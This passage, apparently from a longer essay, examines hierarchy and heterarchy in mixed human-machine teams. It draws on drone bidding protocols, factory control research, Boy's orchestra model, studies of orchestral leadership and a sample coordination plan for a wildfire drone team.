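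Bidding copes well with breakdowns. If drone 3 stops responding, drone 1 can announce the job again, and no single drone's failure stops all the bidding. But when all members are busy, announcements bring no bids and clog the radio, so Smith reverses the procedure and lets idle members announce that they are available. Urgent work can also be delayed, because bids in his test system are binding and a machine that wins several jobs does them in the order they arrived.

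Smith recommends the protocol for problems that divide into fairly large, independent jobs. It therefore suits the drones' pooled search much better than their joint attack on one flank.

### Mixed initiative and the duet

For closer collaboration, designers use mixed initiative, in which any member can start or redirect part of the activity when it has something to contribute. Johnson and colleagues describe an early version by the roboticist Terrence Fong. His robot could ask a person "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. Johnson and colleagues extend the idea so that machines can also help people. A drone might ask a lead whether a grey patch is smoke or mist, and the planning agent might warn the same lead, unprompted, about a change in the wind.

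Taking the initiative is different from having authority. If a planning agent proposes a retreat but only the commander can order one, the agent has taken the initiative within an ordinary hierarchy. In a heterarchy, the member who proposes an action must sometimes also be able to decide on it.

Johnson and colleagues' own method, coactive design, starts from what team members need from one another. They borrow an example from the linguist Herbert Clark, who compared playing music alone with playing it in a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both cases. Alone, she can slow down wherever she likes, but with a violinist she has to let him hear where she is, keep a pulse he can follow, and respond when he pushes ahead. Similarly, a machine that does its own job perfectly may still be a poor partner if it doesn't coordinate with its teammates in these ways.

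Each of those demands on the pianist corresponds to a requirement in coactive design:

- **Observability:** members can see the relevant parts of one another's condition, and of what each knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. A drone shows the leads how much water and charge it has left.
- **Predictability:** members' actions are regular enough for others to plan around. A drone that leaves to refill always takes the same corridor.
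- **Directability:** members can influence one another's behaviour, through orders but also through suggestions and warnings. A lead can call a drone off, and a drone's warning can make the lead move.

*How to make automated systems team players*, an earlier work on the same problem, named observability and directability as the two essentials. Adding predictability matters a great deal when the lead can change. In a fixed chain of command, a drone needs to be predictable mainly to its own lead. If either of two leads might take it over at short notice, it has to be predictable to both.

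Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each to support the relationships the team needs, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. A lead who receives every sensor reading from eight drones may well miss the one that matters.

A team that expects to change leaders can check beforehand which changes would work by using a table that lists each task alongside the different ways of sharing it. In each arrangement, one member performs the task and others support it, and colours show how able each member is. For example, a drone can tell a fire from a sun-warmed roof fairly reliably, and more reliably if a lead also looks at the picture. A lead can do the task too, but only with a drone's camera.

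### Eleven links or sixty-six

The usual complaint about heterarchy is that everyone has to talk to everyone else. A hierarchy arranged as a tree with n members has n − 1 links, while a team in which every pair communicates has n(n − 1)/2. A team of twelve therefore has 11 links as a tree and 66 as a full network. Doubling the team to 24 raises these to 23 and 276.

The larger number is a maximum, and a heterarchy rarely needs that many links. In the auction above, one radio announcement reached everybody at once, and only three drones had anything further to send. The links also differ in how much human effort they take. With three people and nine machines, the 66 pairs consist of 3 pairs of people, 36 pairs of machines and 27 mixed pairs. Drones can exchange positions several times a second without tiring anybody, but the 30 pairs that include a person take more effort.

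If every member sends one message a minute along each of its links, the commander in the tree receives three messages a minute and each lead receives five. In the full network, each of them receives eleven, and most of the extra ones come from machines. The larger number therefore matters when the work is reciprocal across the whole team and people have to read the messages themselves, but far less when members work in small groups or software filters what people see.

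The extra links also make the team harder to split. Cutting any one link in a tree splits the team in two, while isolating even one member of the fully connected team of twelve requires cutting eleven links. That advantage disappears if every link depends on one network, as in the OFFSET trials.

### What factories found

Factory engineers have tried heterarchical control for decades. In a conventional plant, a central scheduler decides which machine works on which part, and when. In a heterarchical one, the parts and machines carry their own software and negotiate with one another, often through some version of the contract net.

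Heterarchy was attractive because central control needs a great deal of current information in one place. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* describes traditional hierarchies as limited by the breadth, quantity and timeliness of the information they require. Heterarchies avoid that limit but give up advantages such as optimal machine loading and clean central records. *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems* (1996) reviews design principles intended to make systems less complex, easier to extend and able to configure themselves. Self-configuration is valuable in a plant that keeps adding machines, since nobody has to rewrite a master plan each time.

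The main problem researchers found with heterarchy is called myopia. In *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems*, Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues (2013) distinguish social myopia, a limited view of what the other members are doing, from temporal myopia, a limited view of what comes next. Either can lead members to make choices that are best for themselves but bad for the whole. Cardin and colleagues add that myopia can even cause deadlock, in which each member is waiting for another.

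The drones' auction has this problem too. Just after drone 3 wins the bidding for the first fire, a second fire starts near a farm. Drone 3 could have reached it in 45 seconds, but drone 4 needs 120.

| Assignment | First fire reached | Second fire reached |
|---|---|---|
| By auction, one fire at a time: drone 3 to the first, drone 4 to the second | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |
| With both fires known: drone 4 to the first, drone 3 to the second | 50 seconds | 45 seconds |

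The auction reached the first fire 10 seconds sooner and the second 75 seconds later. No drone made a mistake, given what it knew. If the team had waited 10 seconds before awarding anything, in case more fires appeared, it would have reached the two fires after 60 and 55 seconds, which is much better than 40 and 120. But if there were only one fire, waiting would let it burn 10 seconds longer. Cardin and colleagues consider some myopia necessary because a member that had to consider the whole system before acting could not react fast.

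Researchers responded with mixed designs. *Intelligent Distributed Production Control* (2011) describes them as combining the predictability of central control with the agility of heterarchical control. In ADACOR, one of several that Cardin and colleagues review, supervisors' schedules guide the machines while production runs normally. When a machine fails or a job is late, the parts of the system reorganise themselves to deal with it. By the ranking test ADACOR is a heterarchy, even though it looks like a hierarchy during normal production. In a later design, POLLUX, the higher level responds to disturbances by giving the lower level more or less freedom.

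Berger and colleagues, including Cardin's co-author Damien Trentesaux, divide the problem differently. One heterarchical system decides which machine gets each product, and a second, modelled on ant trails, finds the product's route to that machine. The first passes its decisions to the second, so the two are related hierarchically. Trying out many routes on a real conveyor would waste time, so virtual copies of the products explore them in speeded-up time while the real products follow the best route found so far. In their simulations, the system could work around disturbances.

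The evidence for mixing hierarchy and heterarchy is encouraging but narrow. In Zambrano Rey and colleagues' simulations, adding a planning horizon and balancing local against global goals beat purely reactive control. Zambrano Rey, Bonte and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control*, added a supervisor to the highly heterarchical controls of an assembly cell and found less myopia, again in simulation. They measured myopia by how much completion times varied, which can be very little even when all of them are slow. Cardin and colleagues also warn that mixed designs run optimally in normal conditions but can't always guarantee a minimum performance after something goes wrong, when the heterarchical part takes over.

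None of this transfers directly to a team on a hillside, because factories are fairly orderly and nearly all the decision-makers in these studies are machines. Cardin and colleagues list integrating people among the unsolved problems. Still, myopia comes from members having too little information and time, as people on a fire ground do.

### Who decides who leads?

If the leader changes with the situation, some rule has to determine who leads when. The main objection to heterarchy is that whoever makes this rule is really at the top, and the changing leaders are only deputies. Crumley's phrase "depending on systemic requirements" doesn't answer this objection, because somebody has to judge what the system requires. Cardin and colleagues are more explicit about factories, where the designer sets how much freedom each part has, or a higher-level part adjusts it during operation.

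One reply is that making a rule and giving orders are different powers. The federation that writes the rules of chess can't tell a player which piece to move. In the same way, an official who decided last winter that the western lead takes over when fire crosses the road gives no orders during the fire. This reply holds as long as the rule stays fixed during the operation. If the official can phone in partway through and name a different leader, the objection is right, and the official belongs at the top of the diagram.

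The objection would also apply to ordinary hierarchies, since somebody designed every chain of command too. If writing the rules always put a person at the top, the consultant who drew a company's organisation chart would outrank its chief executive, which few people would accept.

Members can also make the rule together. The three people in the fire team could agree on it before the season and require all three to consent to any change, so that none of them has authority over the others. A drone in a contract net can decline to bid, but it had no say in the protocol, which its programmers wrote. Today's mixed teams are therefore usually less equal in who makes the rules than the bidding suggests.

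A rule-maker can be subject to somebody else's rules, and these relationships can even form a circle. In many countries, parliament makes the laws, courts can strike them down, and politicians appoint the judges. Each has power over another, so it is hard to name one that is on top.

In practice, the objection is often partly right. If the commander can cancel the western lead's turn at any moment, the commander is permanently above both leads, and the team is semi-heterarchical at most. The team may want that. But the commander can't cancel anything while the radio is down, so the leads and the drones then have only the rule they agreed on beforehand.

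## The orchestra model and how real orchestras work

In Guy André Boy's orchestra model, a rule that the fire team agrees on before the season would be part of its score, the plan that the team shares. The model describes a team of specialists who each know their own job better than any commander could. They keep together through the shared plan, a coordinator and close attention to one another. Boy offers the orchestra as a replacement for the army as a model for teams. A symphony orchestra also has one person at the front whom everybody else follows, which makes it a less obvious replacement.

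### How the model came out of PAUSA

PAUSA is a French acronym for the distribution of authority in the aeronautical system. Boy (2023), in *Human-machine teaming issues impacting contemporary airspace safety*, dates the project to 2006–2008. France's aviation administration and the aeronautical industry sponsored it, and nine organisations took part.

Air traffic control was changing at the time. Controllers once had to guess where each aircraft was and where it would go next. Radar let them see where it was, and in the next phase they would also know its path in advance. Boy thinks this could reduce uncertainty considerably but make the plan more rigid.

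Authority was the other problem, as the Überlingen collision had shown. Boy and Grote (2009) called for clearer definitions of distributing, sharing, delegating and trading authority. They also proposed measures of stability and flexibility to help designers judge "who is in charge and when". PAUSA treated the airspace as a system of many agents and studied how those agents divided functions, delegated tasks and passed on information. Boy published the comparison with the orchestra in 2009.

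Boy later applied the orchestra model beyond aviation. *From automation to tangible interactive objects* (Boy, 2014) argues that companies and government agencies had copied a top-down military model, while new technology was letting people deal with one another directly. His example is a shopper who used to follow a list and now phones home from the shop to ask what the household needs. Jobs were also becoming more specialised, which he describes as a shift from soldiers to musicians. If an organisation keeps its old structure while its members work in the new way, he expects problems with consistency and synchronisation.

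This comparison simplifies the army. Real armies have surgeons, signallers and pilots, and their units talk to one another as well as to headquarters. The comparison also conflates a change in who may inform whom with a change in who may give orders.

### The parts of the model

Boy has described the parts several times, with small variations. The table combines the versions in *Human-centered design of complex systems* (2017) and *Orchestrating Human Systems Integration Looking for the Right Mix for Human-Machine Teaming* (2020), and adds an example of each part from a single airline flight.

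| In the orchestra | Boy's counterpart at work | On one flight |
|---|---|---|
| Music theory | The shared concepts and language of the field | Standard radio phrases, flight levels, named points on the map |
| Scores | Tasks and coordinated requirements | The flight plan, the published arrival route, checklists |
| Composers | Designers and systems architects | The people who design routes and procedures, and the airline's planner |
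| Conductors | Managers who coordinate the activity | The controller of each sector of airspace |
| Musicians | Human and machine operators | Pilots, the autopilot, the navigation software |
| Audience | End users and others with a stake | Passengers and the airline |

In Boy's model, the same person can have different roles at different times. While a manufacturer is designing a new airliner, the engineers are like instrument makers and the pilots are like composers, because pilots know what people will want to do with the aircraft. Once it is flying, those pilots are musicians. Because a large project has many teams, Boy also speaks of an orchestra of orchestras.

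In 2017 Boy doubted that engineers could build machine agents good enough to perceive and act on context, except in very local cases such as diagnosing a particular fault. Machines have improved a great deal since then, but the orchestra model never required agents with that broader ability, because a machine with a narrow job can still be one of the musicians, as a triangle player is.

### A flight through busy airspace

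Suppose an airliner is flying to a crowded airport. Its planner has filed a route, and the crew and controllers all know the standard arrival procedure. Boy puts a fourth control loop, air traffic management, above the aircraft's autopilot, guidance and navigation systems. This loop connects the aircraft to the ground and has a time scale of about ten minutes. The controller acts as the conductor in this loop, slowing one aircraft and turning another slightly so that they reach the runway one at a time.

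Then a thunderstorm grows across the arrival route. (Boy attributes almost 70% of delays at big airports to incorrect weather planning.) The pilots see a gap to the left on their own radar and ask to turn towards it. The controller checks for other traffic, approves the turn and sends the next two aircraft the same way. The written score no longer applies, but the music theory still does, and everybody understands the new instructions at once. The musicians have passed information up to the conductor, who has used it to direct players who had not yet seen the gap.

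The comparison works well up to this point, but it has some weaknesses. The flight changes controllers repeatedly as it passes through several sectors, whereas an orchestra usually keeps one conductor for a whole piece. The crew have probably never rehearsed with any of these controllers. Aircraft also join and leave all evening, each bound for its own gate, while an orchestra starts and finishes together. Unlike a wrong note, a mistake by the crew or a controller can endanger people.

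### Supervision, mediation and common understanding

Boy lists three ways agents can interact: supervision, mediation and cooperation by common understanding. The list does not include definitions or indicate which are hierarchical, but the ordinary meanings of the terms are a fair guide.

In supervision, one agent directs and monitors another, as a pilot does with an autopilot. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) calls this vertical cooperation and describes it as hierarchical. But a team whose supervisors change with the situation is a heterarchy.

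Mediation puts something between the agents, such as a person or a shared display. Two crews who never speak can avoid each other because both see the same picture of the traffic. Mediation is not hierarchical as long as the go-between only passes on information, but a go-between whose instructions are binding has become a supervisor. TCAS, the onboard collision-warning device, comes close to supervising, since the units on two converging aircraft coordinate which should climb and which should descend, then advise the pilots.

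In cooperation by common understanding, agents know enough about one another's work to adjust to each other directly. For example, a co-pilot who hears the captain discussing a diversion looks up the weather at the other airport before the captain asks. This form of cooperation doesn't require a ranking, but it can work well within one, as it does here, where the captain outranks the co-pilot.

An orchestra has all three. The conductor supervises, and the score mediates between a flautist and a double bass player who may never discuss the piece. Two violinists who share a music stand adjust to each other by ear. Calling a team an orchestra therefore doesn't specify how its members interact, much less who may overrule whom. Researchers have tried to measure some of these interactions by recording how musicians move.

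### Two conductors and eight violins

For *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics* (2012), D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues recorded eight violinists from an orchestra in Ferrara under two conductors. The violinists played five pieces three times with each conductor, for a total of 30 recordings. Cameras tracked a marker on each bow and one on the tip of the baton 240 times a second.

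To estimate who influenced whom, the researchers used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal helps to predict another. The first step is to predict a bow's acceleration from its own ten previous values:

bow(t) = a₁·bow(t−1) + … + a₁₀·bow(t−10) + error

The second step adds the ten previous values of the baton:

bow(t) = a₁·bow(t−1) + … + a₁₀·bow(t−10) + b₁·baton(t−1) + … + b₁₀·baton(t−10) + error

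If the second formula predicts the bow significantly better, the baton "Granger-causes" the bow. D'Ausilio and colleagues divided each piece into short overlapping windows and counted how often this happened. They measured the violinists' influence on one another in a similar way, after accounting for the conductor's influence. Ten other musicians, who did not know what the study was about, then listened to the recordings and rated them.

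| Piece | Conductor's influence on the violinists | Violinists' influence on one another | Listeners' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No significant difference | Differed between conductors | No significant difference |
| 3 | Higher with the first conductor | Lower with the first conductor | Better with the first conductor |
| 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
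| 5 | Higher with the first conductor | No significant difference | Better with the second conductor |

D'Ausilio and colleagues conclude that a performance improves when the conductor influences the players more and they influence one another less, and suggest that this "might be the essence of leadership". Only piece 3 shows that pattern. In piece 5 the first conductor again had more influence, but the listeners preferred the second. The researchers infer that stronger direction may do harm unless the players' influence on one another also falls. That is possible, but two pieces are very little evidence for such a rule. Across all five pieces, the listeners had no overall preference between the conductors.

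Granger causality also doesn't prove causation, despite its name. A falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it, and a baton's movements can help to predict a bow's because both follow the score, even if the violinist isn't watching. D'Ausilio and colleagues reply that the score was the same for both conductors, so it can't explain the difference between them. That is a good reply, but a conductor who beats time further ahead of the players might still look more influential.

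If the result for piece 3 holds more widely, it is a problem for a model in which communication among the players is valuable. But it doesn't necessarily mean that listening to one another is bad, because violinists who are all following a clear beat may have fewer errors to correct among themselves.

### When the first violins turned round

In a later experiment, reported in *Multi-layer adaptation of group coordination in musical ensembles*, Hilt, Badino and colleagues (2019) changed what the players could see. The chamber orchestra had two sections of four violinists, ten other players and, again, two conductors. It played excerpts from Rossini and Malipiero. The first violins normally faced the conductor, but in half of the 24 trials they faced the second violins instead, with their backs to the conductor.

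The researchers tracked head movements as well as bow movements. Bowing produces the sound, while head movements may carry more of the expression. The ranking for bow movements was much the same in both arrangements. The conductor influenced both violin sections more than they influenced the conductor, and the first violins influenced the second violins more than the reverse. The only significant change was that the first violins had less influence on the conductor.

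In the players' head movements, by contrast, the first violins led the second violins in the normal arrangement, but the second violins led the first after the turn. The second violins and the conductor also influenced each other more. Hilt and colleagues think the second violins became the centre of communication because they were the only section face to face with everybody. Movements within the second violins became less alike, perhaps because the players were now attending to others, while movements within the first violins became more alike.

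The reversal came mainly from the first violins losing influence, since the second violins' influence on them did not rise significantly. It therefore only partly resembles a small heterarchy, in which the lead passes to whoever has the best view. The second violins became relatively more influential in one kind of movement, but nobody gained the right to overrule anybody else, and a conductor who disliked the result could still have stopped the music.

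More puzzlingly, the conductor's measured influence on the first violins did not fall significantly when they could no longer see the conductor. Hilt and colleagues point to memory, the printed music and what the players could still hear or sense. These explanations are plausible, but they also suggest that the measure picks up a good deal besides players following the conductor, which is a reason for caution about the Ferrara results too. Hilt and colleagues also report that the conductors' head movements became more predictable after the turn, but they describe their measure as a sum of squared errors. A higher value would normally mean that the movements were less predictable, so this finding is best left aside.

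A well-rehearsed group kept playing when one section lost sight of its conductor, and this result is useful for the fire team. The violinists knew the pieces and had the notes in front of them. Drones that lose the commander's radio link would need something equivalent, but the actions a fire will require aren't written out in advance.

### Directive conductors and powerless players

Surveys can cover many more orchestras than motion-capture studies can. Pang and Wei (2026), in *The social hierarchies and intra-group dynamics of symphony orchestras*, review two German surveys. In the first, Boerner, Krause and Gebert (2004) studied 30 orchestras and found that directive, charismatic leadership was associated with higher ratings of quality. Pang and Wei suggest that central direction may make coordination easier when many people have to synchronize their actions closely.

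The second survey, by Boerner and von Streit in 2007, covered 22 orchestras and looked at transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires people with a vision instead of mainly correcting errors and enforcing rules. Outside ratings of artistic quality were higher mainly where this style coincided with a good mood among the musicians, and an increase in only one of the two did not bring a comparable gain.

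Both results are correlations, and good orchestras may simply attract impressive conductors. The surveys also compare styles of conducting in orchestras that all had conductors, so they can suggest how to run a hierarchy but can't show whether an orchestra would play better or worse without a conductor.

The conductor ranks above the principals, who lead the sections, and the principals rank above the section players. A principal turns the conductor's idea of a phrase into practical instructions about bowing or breathing, and carries the section's concerns upwards. Pang and Wei note that this can leave principals with divided loyalties. The sector leads in the fire team have a similar job.

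Section players are highly skilled but have little control over interpretation or the pace of rehearsal. Symphony musicians in Denmark reported less influence at work, lower job satisfaction and higher emotional demands than the general workforce. Second violinists, who were briefly prominent in Hilt's experiment, scored lower on influence than several other groups. In a Norwegian study of 1,607 members of the musicians' union, orchestral players reported less control than musicians in some other roles.

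In Finland, symphony musicians had three times the odds of reporting bullying or psychological violence compared with the general workforce. This is a little less than three times the probability; if 5% of the general workforce reported it, about 14% of musicians would. As Pang and Wei stress, none of these studies shows that hierarchy is the cause. Orchestras also differ from other workplaces in their competitiveness and constant public exposure.

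Even so, the surveys undermine the idea that musicians are free of the kind of command soldiers work under. They also point to a risk for mixed teams. Pang and Wei argue that section players may keep quiet about problems because they expect a bad reception, and that principals may filter what they pass on. Although a drone will report an empty tank to anyone, a junior firefighter who thinks the commander has misread the wind may not speak up, even with a good radio.

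### Playing without a conductor

Small ensembles usually manage without a conductor. A string quartet has six pairs of players, and each player can watch the other three. An orchestra of 80 has 3,160 pairs, and its members sit too far apart to follow all the others. Hilt and colleagues cite work by Badino and others in which the members of professional quartets shared the role of leader. In another experiment, by Chang and colleagues, the members of a quartet influenced one another less when they faced away from each other. Body sway in quartets also carries information about who is leading and who is following, according to research summarised in *Coordination dynamics of multi-agent interaction in a musical ensemble* (Proksch, Reeves and colleagues, 2022).

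Sharing the lead in this sense is still a form of influence. A quartet can be flat, with four equal votes on every question, while the musical lead passes back and forth between the first violin and the cello. The quartet is a heterarchy in the fuller sense only if the players also agree that, for example, whoever has the melody may decide how to shape it.

The Orpheus Chamber Orchestra, founded in New York in 1972, is a clearer case. It has no regular conductor, and the ranking of its players changes with the piece. For each work, a small core group plans the interpretation and then guides the full orchestra's rehearsals. A violinist who leads one symphony may sit at the back for the next. Boy's remark about groups, that today's expert leader may be a follower another day, fits Orpheus much better than it fits a symphony orchestra.

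Orpheus's long career shows that a group of a few dozen experts can change leaders and still play to a high standard. But its players know well in advance who will lead each piece, and they have time to rehearse. A team that has to change leaders when a fire crosses the road at dusk gets no such notice, and it has no time to rehearse unless it has already practised that particular handover.

Proksch and colleagues studied a piece for wind orchestra by Daisuke Shimizu that begins with no conductor on stage and every musician apparently warming up. A few gradually begin a melody, the conductor walks on, and the whole orchestra joins in. The researchers analysed one audio recording by measuring how often the sound returned to a similar state. The coordinated part was more repetitive and stable than the opening, but also more varied in its patterns.

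We can't attribute the difference to the conductor, because the written music changes at the same moment. The composer created even the disorder, by instructing the players in their parts to play at random. The absence of a visible leader on stage is therefore weak evidence about who decided what the players would do.

### Machines in the ensemble

*Creativity and Visual Communication from Machine to Musician* (2024) describes a robotic camera that guides a group of human musicians through a series of sustained chords. The machine has the score, which the musicians can't see. Any musician can raise a hand to show that they are not content with the harmony, and the machine then gives everyone an instruction and a cue to change. A player can therefore start a change but can't choose what it will be. This is a much stricter hierarchy than an ordinary orchestra, where the players have read their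 parts.

*The ACCompanion* (2023) describes a machine that follows a human pianist, adjusting the timing and expression of its accompaniment to match. One of its developers performed a Brahms dance for four hands with it in public, and members of the audience tried it too. In one piece, the system mistook the time between an opening chord and a run of fast notes for a pause. It then lost its place and adopted a tempo that made playing together impossible.

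A pianist who tried the system felt that it reacted more than it acted, like a human partner with little experience of ensemble playing. Two partners who only react can end up waiting for each other. A good accompanist follows most of the time but also keeps their own pulse, which the other player can rely on.

### Is a symphony orchestra a heterarchy?

A symphony orchestra in rehearsal or performance is a hierarchy with three main levels, because the ranking of who may overrule whom is the same in each of these situations. If the violins and the brass disagree about the tempo, the conductor decides. If two violinists disagree about a bowing, their principal decides, and the conductor can overrule the principal. An oboist may have great freedom in a solo, but only because the conductor allows it.

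There are exceptions. A concerto soloist may set the pace while the conductor follows, and the two have to negotiate if they disagree. Players in some orchestras also choose their conductor. The members of the Berlin Philharmonic, for example, elect their chief conductor, so they have authority over the conductor when they vote but follow the conductor when they play. This makes the orchestra a heterarchy over several years, though not during a symphony.

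Boy could answer that he never meant the comparison as a theory of rank. When he contrasts the two models, he says that information flows mostly downwards in the army and in many directions in the orchestra. On that reading, the orchestra is a good illustration of a hierarchy whose members also communicate sideways. It would then fit many existing teams, including a fire crew whose drones share wind readings but take orders only from their own leads, though it would not be an alternative to the chain of command.

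Three features of the model remain useful even so. One is that the conductor directs people whose expertise differs from the conductor's own, and usually can't play the oboe as well as the oboist. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* distinguishes cooperation that adds more of the same capacity from cooperation that combines complementary know-how. Violinists playing the same line are an example of the first, and a violinist and an oboist are an example of the second. The eight drones are like the violinists, while a drone's camera and a sector lead's knowledge of the hillside complement each other.

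Another is the shared score, although normally only the conductor has all of it. Players read only their own parts, with a few cues from other instruments, and learn in rehearsal how the parts fit together. A fire team that gave each drone its own instructions and kept the whole plan in the planning agent would copy the orchestra quite accurately, but it would depend heavily on that agent. If other members may have to take the lead, they need access to more of the plan than a violinist has of the score.

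The third is mutual listening. Pang and Wei explain that small differences in timing are common among expert musicians, who stay together through continual tiny adjustments. D'Ausilio and colleagues add that players can't do this by reaction alone, because feedback arrives too late for smooth movement. Each player has to anticipate what the others will do and correct the prediction afterwards. This is why predictability matters so much in a team without constant orders, and why a faster network can't easily replace rehearsal.

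A jazz group keeps these three features and relaxes the ranking. The players may agree on little more than a tune, a sequence of chords and an order of solos. During a saxophone solo the pianist and drummer support the saxophonist, and a few minutes later the saxophonist is silent or supporting the pianist. Proksch and colleagues describe experiments by Walton and others in which improvising musicians constrained one another and thereby produced more complex patterns than any of them would alone. Those experiments measured movement and sound, so they provide little evidence about authority. Many jazz groups have a bandleader who chooses the tunes and can cut a solo short, which makes them semi-heterarchical.

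The jazz group is the closer comparison for the fire at dusk. The leads can't know in advance which drones will have water or where the sparks will land, but they can agree on some standard moves and on a signal for handing over the lead. The risk is that two of them take over at once, which matters more at a fire than in a jazz club because they could send the same drone to different fires.

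## Composers and coordinators in mixed teams

Jazz players who agree on an order of solos before the first set are composing, if only a little. A drummer who catches the saxophonist's eye to signal that time is up is coordinating. Boy calls the composer's part prescribed coordination and the conductor's part effective coordination. ("Effective" here seems to have the sense of the French *effectif*, or actual. A conductor who is making a mess of the concert is still engaged in effective coordination.)

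Composer and coordinator are jobs, so one member can hold both. The commander of the fire team might write the plan in March and direct the firefighting in August. A machine can also hold either job.

### Do more autonomous members need more rules?

Boy suggests, as one of three claims for investigation, that agents with more autonomy need more coordination rules. He offers no data for this, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose eight fires are burning and each of the eight drones picks one at random. The chance that they pick eight different fires is 8!/8⁸, about 1 in 400, and on average nearly three fires get no drone at all. A lead who assigned the targets would avoid this, so drones that choose for themselves need something to replace the lead's orders.

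A single rule might be enough to coordinate the drones: each drone announces its target, and no drone may take a target that another has already announced. The same rule would work for eighty drones. More freedom therefore creates more to coordinate, but it doesn't always require more rules. Similarly, a traffic light gives every driver an order, while drivers at a roundabout judge for themselves when to go and coordinate mainly through one rule about giving way.

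The claim also depends on what autonomy means. Boy adds that agents become more autonomous as they get better at coordinating with others. But an agent that coordinates well should need fewer written rules, just as two experienced pilots need less of a script than two students. The claim therefore seems to hold only if autonomy means freedom rather than skill, and a designer can easily give a machine more freedom without making it more skilled.

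*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes a similar case. In Anthropic's tool, a lead agent hands out searches to subagents. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. The engineers responded by adding rules about effort to the instructions. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 uses of a tool such as web search, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 uses each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. This is some evidence for Boy's claim, but it comes only from one company's account of one product, and the engineers say they generally preferred good heuristics to rigid rules.

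### Writing the score

Composing starts with dividing the goal into jobs, which must together achieve it without overlapping so much that members waste effort. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents a short brief such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

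The composer then assigns roles. Boy describes a role by its purpose, the conditions in which it applies and the resources it requires. His example is a postman who delivers letters in one neighbourhood during working hours, using a bicycle, a bag and the ability to match an address to a door. The neighbourhood and hours limit the postman's duty, and without the bicycle he might be unable to perform it.

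The composer must next set limits. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which members can break but incur a penalty. For the drones, keeping clear of people might be a hard constraint and saving battery a soft one. The composer also has to arrange handovers, which need a reply as well as an announcement. Until the eastern lead replies, nobody can be sure whether one person, two or none is directing the drops along the road.

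Finally, the composer should state when the plan no longer applies, which is easy to forget. Nobody can list every possible surprise, but a composer can choose a few signs that are easy to check and say what everyone should do when one appears.

A short score for the wildfire team might look like this:

1. Keep the fire east of the road. People come before buildings, and buildings before forest.
2. The eastern lead directs drones 1 to 4 on the east side. The western lead directs drones 5 to 8 on the west side. The planning agent keeps the map up to date and runs the queue for water.
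3. On open hillside, a drone announces a drop and makes it after 30 seconds unless its lead objects. Within 200 metres of a person, it needs its lead's consent.
4. Drones refill at the lake, one at a time, and fly there by the northern corridor.
5. If fire crosses the road, the western lead takes over all drops along it by saying "I have the road". The handover takes effect when the eastern lead answers "You have the road".
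6. A drone that loses contact with its lead stops dropping water and keeps searching.
7. This plan lapses if gusts pass 60 km/h, if fewer than four drones are flying, or if anybody's position is unknown. All drones then land at the launch site unless a lead orders otherwise.

### A helicopter at the lake

One evening a helicopter from the next county arrives at the lake to fill its bucket. Nobody told the fire team it was coming. Drone 3 is already in the northern corridor, with drones 1 and 2 waiting behind it. The wind is light, all eight drones are flying and everyone on the team knows where the others are, so rule 7 doesn't apply. The plan is still in force, but following it would send three drones into the helicopter's path.

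Someone first has to notice the problem. Here the planning agent does so by comparing drone 3's camera picture with the map and finding an aircraft that shouldn't be there. This differs from checking each member's work, because all three drones are doing exactly what they should. The problem is how their movements fit with the other aircraft's.

The quickest remedy is to change the drones' timing, so the agent holds drones 1 and 2 at the start of the corridor and turns drone 3 back. It also has to choose what information to pass on. The helicopter's pilot needs to know that drones are nearby. The two leads need to know that their water will be late, but they don't need continuous updates on the helicopter's position.

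The eastern lead then wants drone 3 to dash in and fill up before the helicopter descends, but the western lead, whose own drones will soon need the lake, wants everyone to stay well clear until the pilot has replied. Somebody has to settle this disagreement. If the helicopter is going to keep coming back, the team also has to repair the plan by finding another place to refill, such as a swimming pool, and a new route to it.

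Repair can create coordinating jobs that the original plan didn't include. In another of Boy's examples, most postmen go on strike and those still at work need temporary helpers. An experienced postman, whose job was to deliver letters, now has to train, supervise and assess the newcomers.

The planning agent could hold the drones because rule 2 put it in charge of the queue. No rule allows it to move the refilling point, so it has to ask the commander about the swimming pool. It has no authority over the helicopter.

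### Does a coordinator need authority?

A coordinator often needs no authority, because information is enough when everyone would rather fit in with the others than get their own way. The pilot and both leads want to avoid a collision, so once each knows where the others will be, they will probably keep apart without orders.

Coordination isn't always enough when interests conflict. Suppose only drone 4 has any water left and both leads want it. A mediator, who by definition can't impose a decision, may still find an arrangement that both leads accept, such as giving drone 4 to the east now and the next two loads to the west. So even a real conflict can be coordinated without the right to command. But mediation takes time, and either lead can refuse. When mediation fails in a business dispute, the parties can go to court, but the leads at a fire have no court to decide for them, so the water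 goes unused.

Ambulance dispatchers are a harder case. They do have authority, but only over which crew goes where. They are usually not the crews' managers, and they can't overrule a paramedic about how to treat a patient, but a crew is expected to go where they send it. When a rule such as sending the nearest free ambulance gives a clear answer, the dispatcher is arguably only applying it, and the authority belongs to whoever wrote the rule. But if two calls come in and only one ambulance is free, the dispatcher may have to judge which patient is in more danger, and the crew has to accept that judgement.

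A coordinator needs authority when members' demands conflict, delay would do harm, and the score doesn't include a rule for resolving the conflict. That authority can be very narrow. The planning agent could decide who refills next but not where the water goes. If the team doesn't trust a machine even with that, the composer can add a tie-breaking rule, for instance that the sector with people in danger goes first.

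A coordinator without authority can still steer a team by controlling who learns what, and when. If the planning agent tells the eastern lead about drone 4 a minute before the western lead, the east will probably get the water. Sending such news to both leads at once is an easy precaution.

### PRODEC and the fighter pilots

Boy and Morel (2022), in *The machine as a partner*, describe a method called PRODEC that a composer can use to find gaps in a score before anyone's safety depends on it. The name combines "procedural" and "declarative". A procedural scenario sets out who does what and in which order, much like a score. A declarative scenario lists the functions the team needs, the people or machines that could perform them, and the resources they would use.

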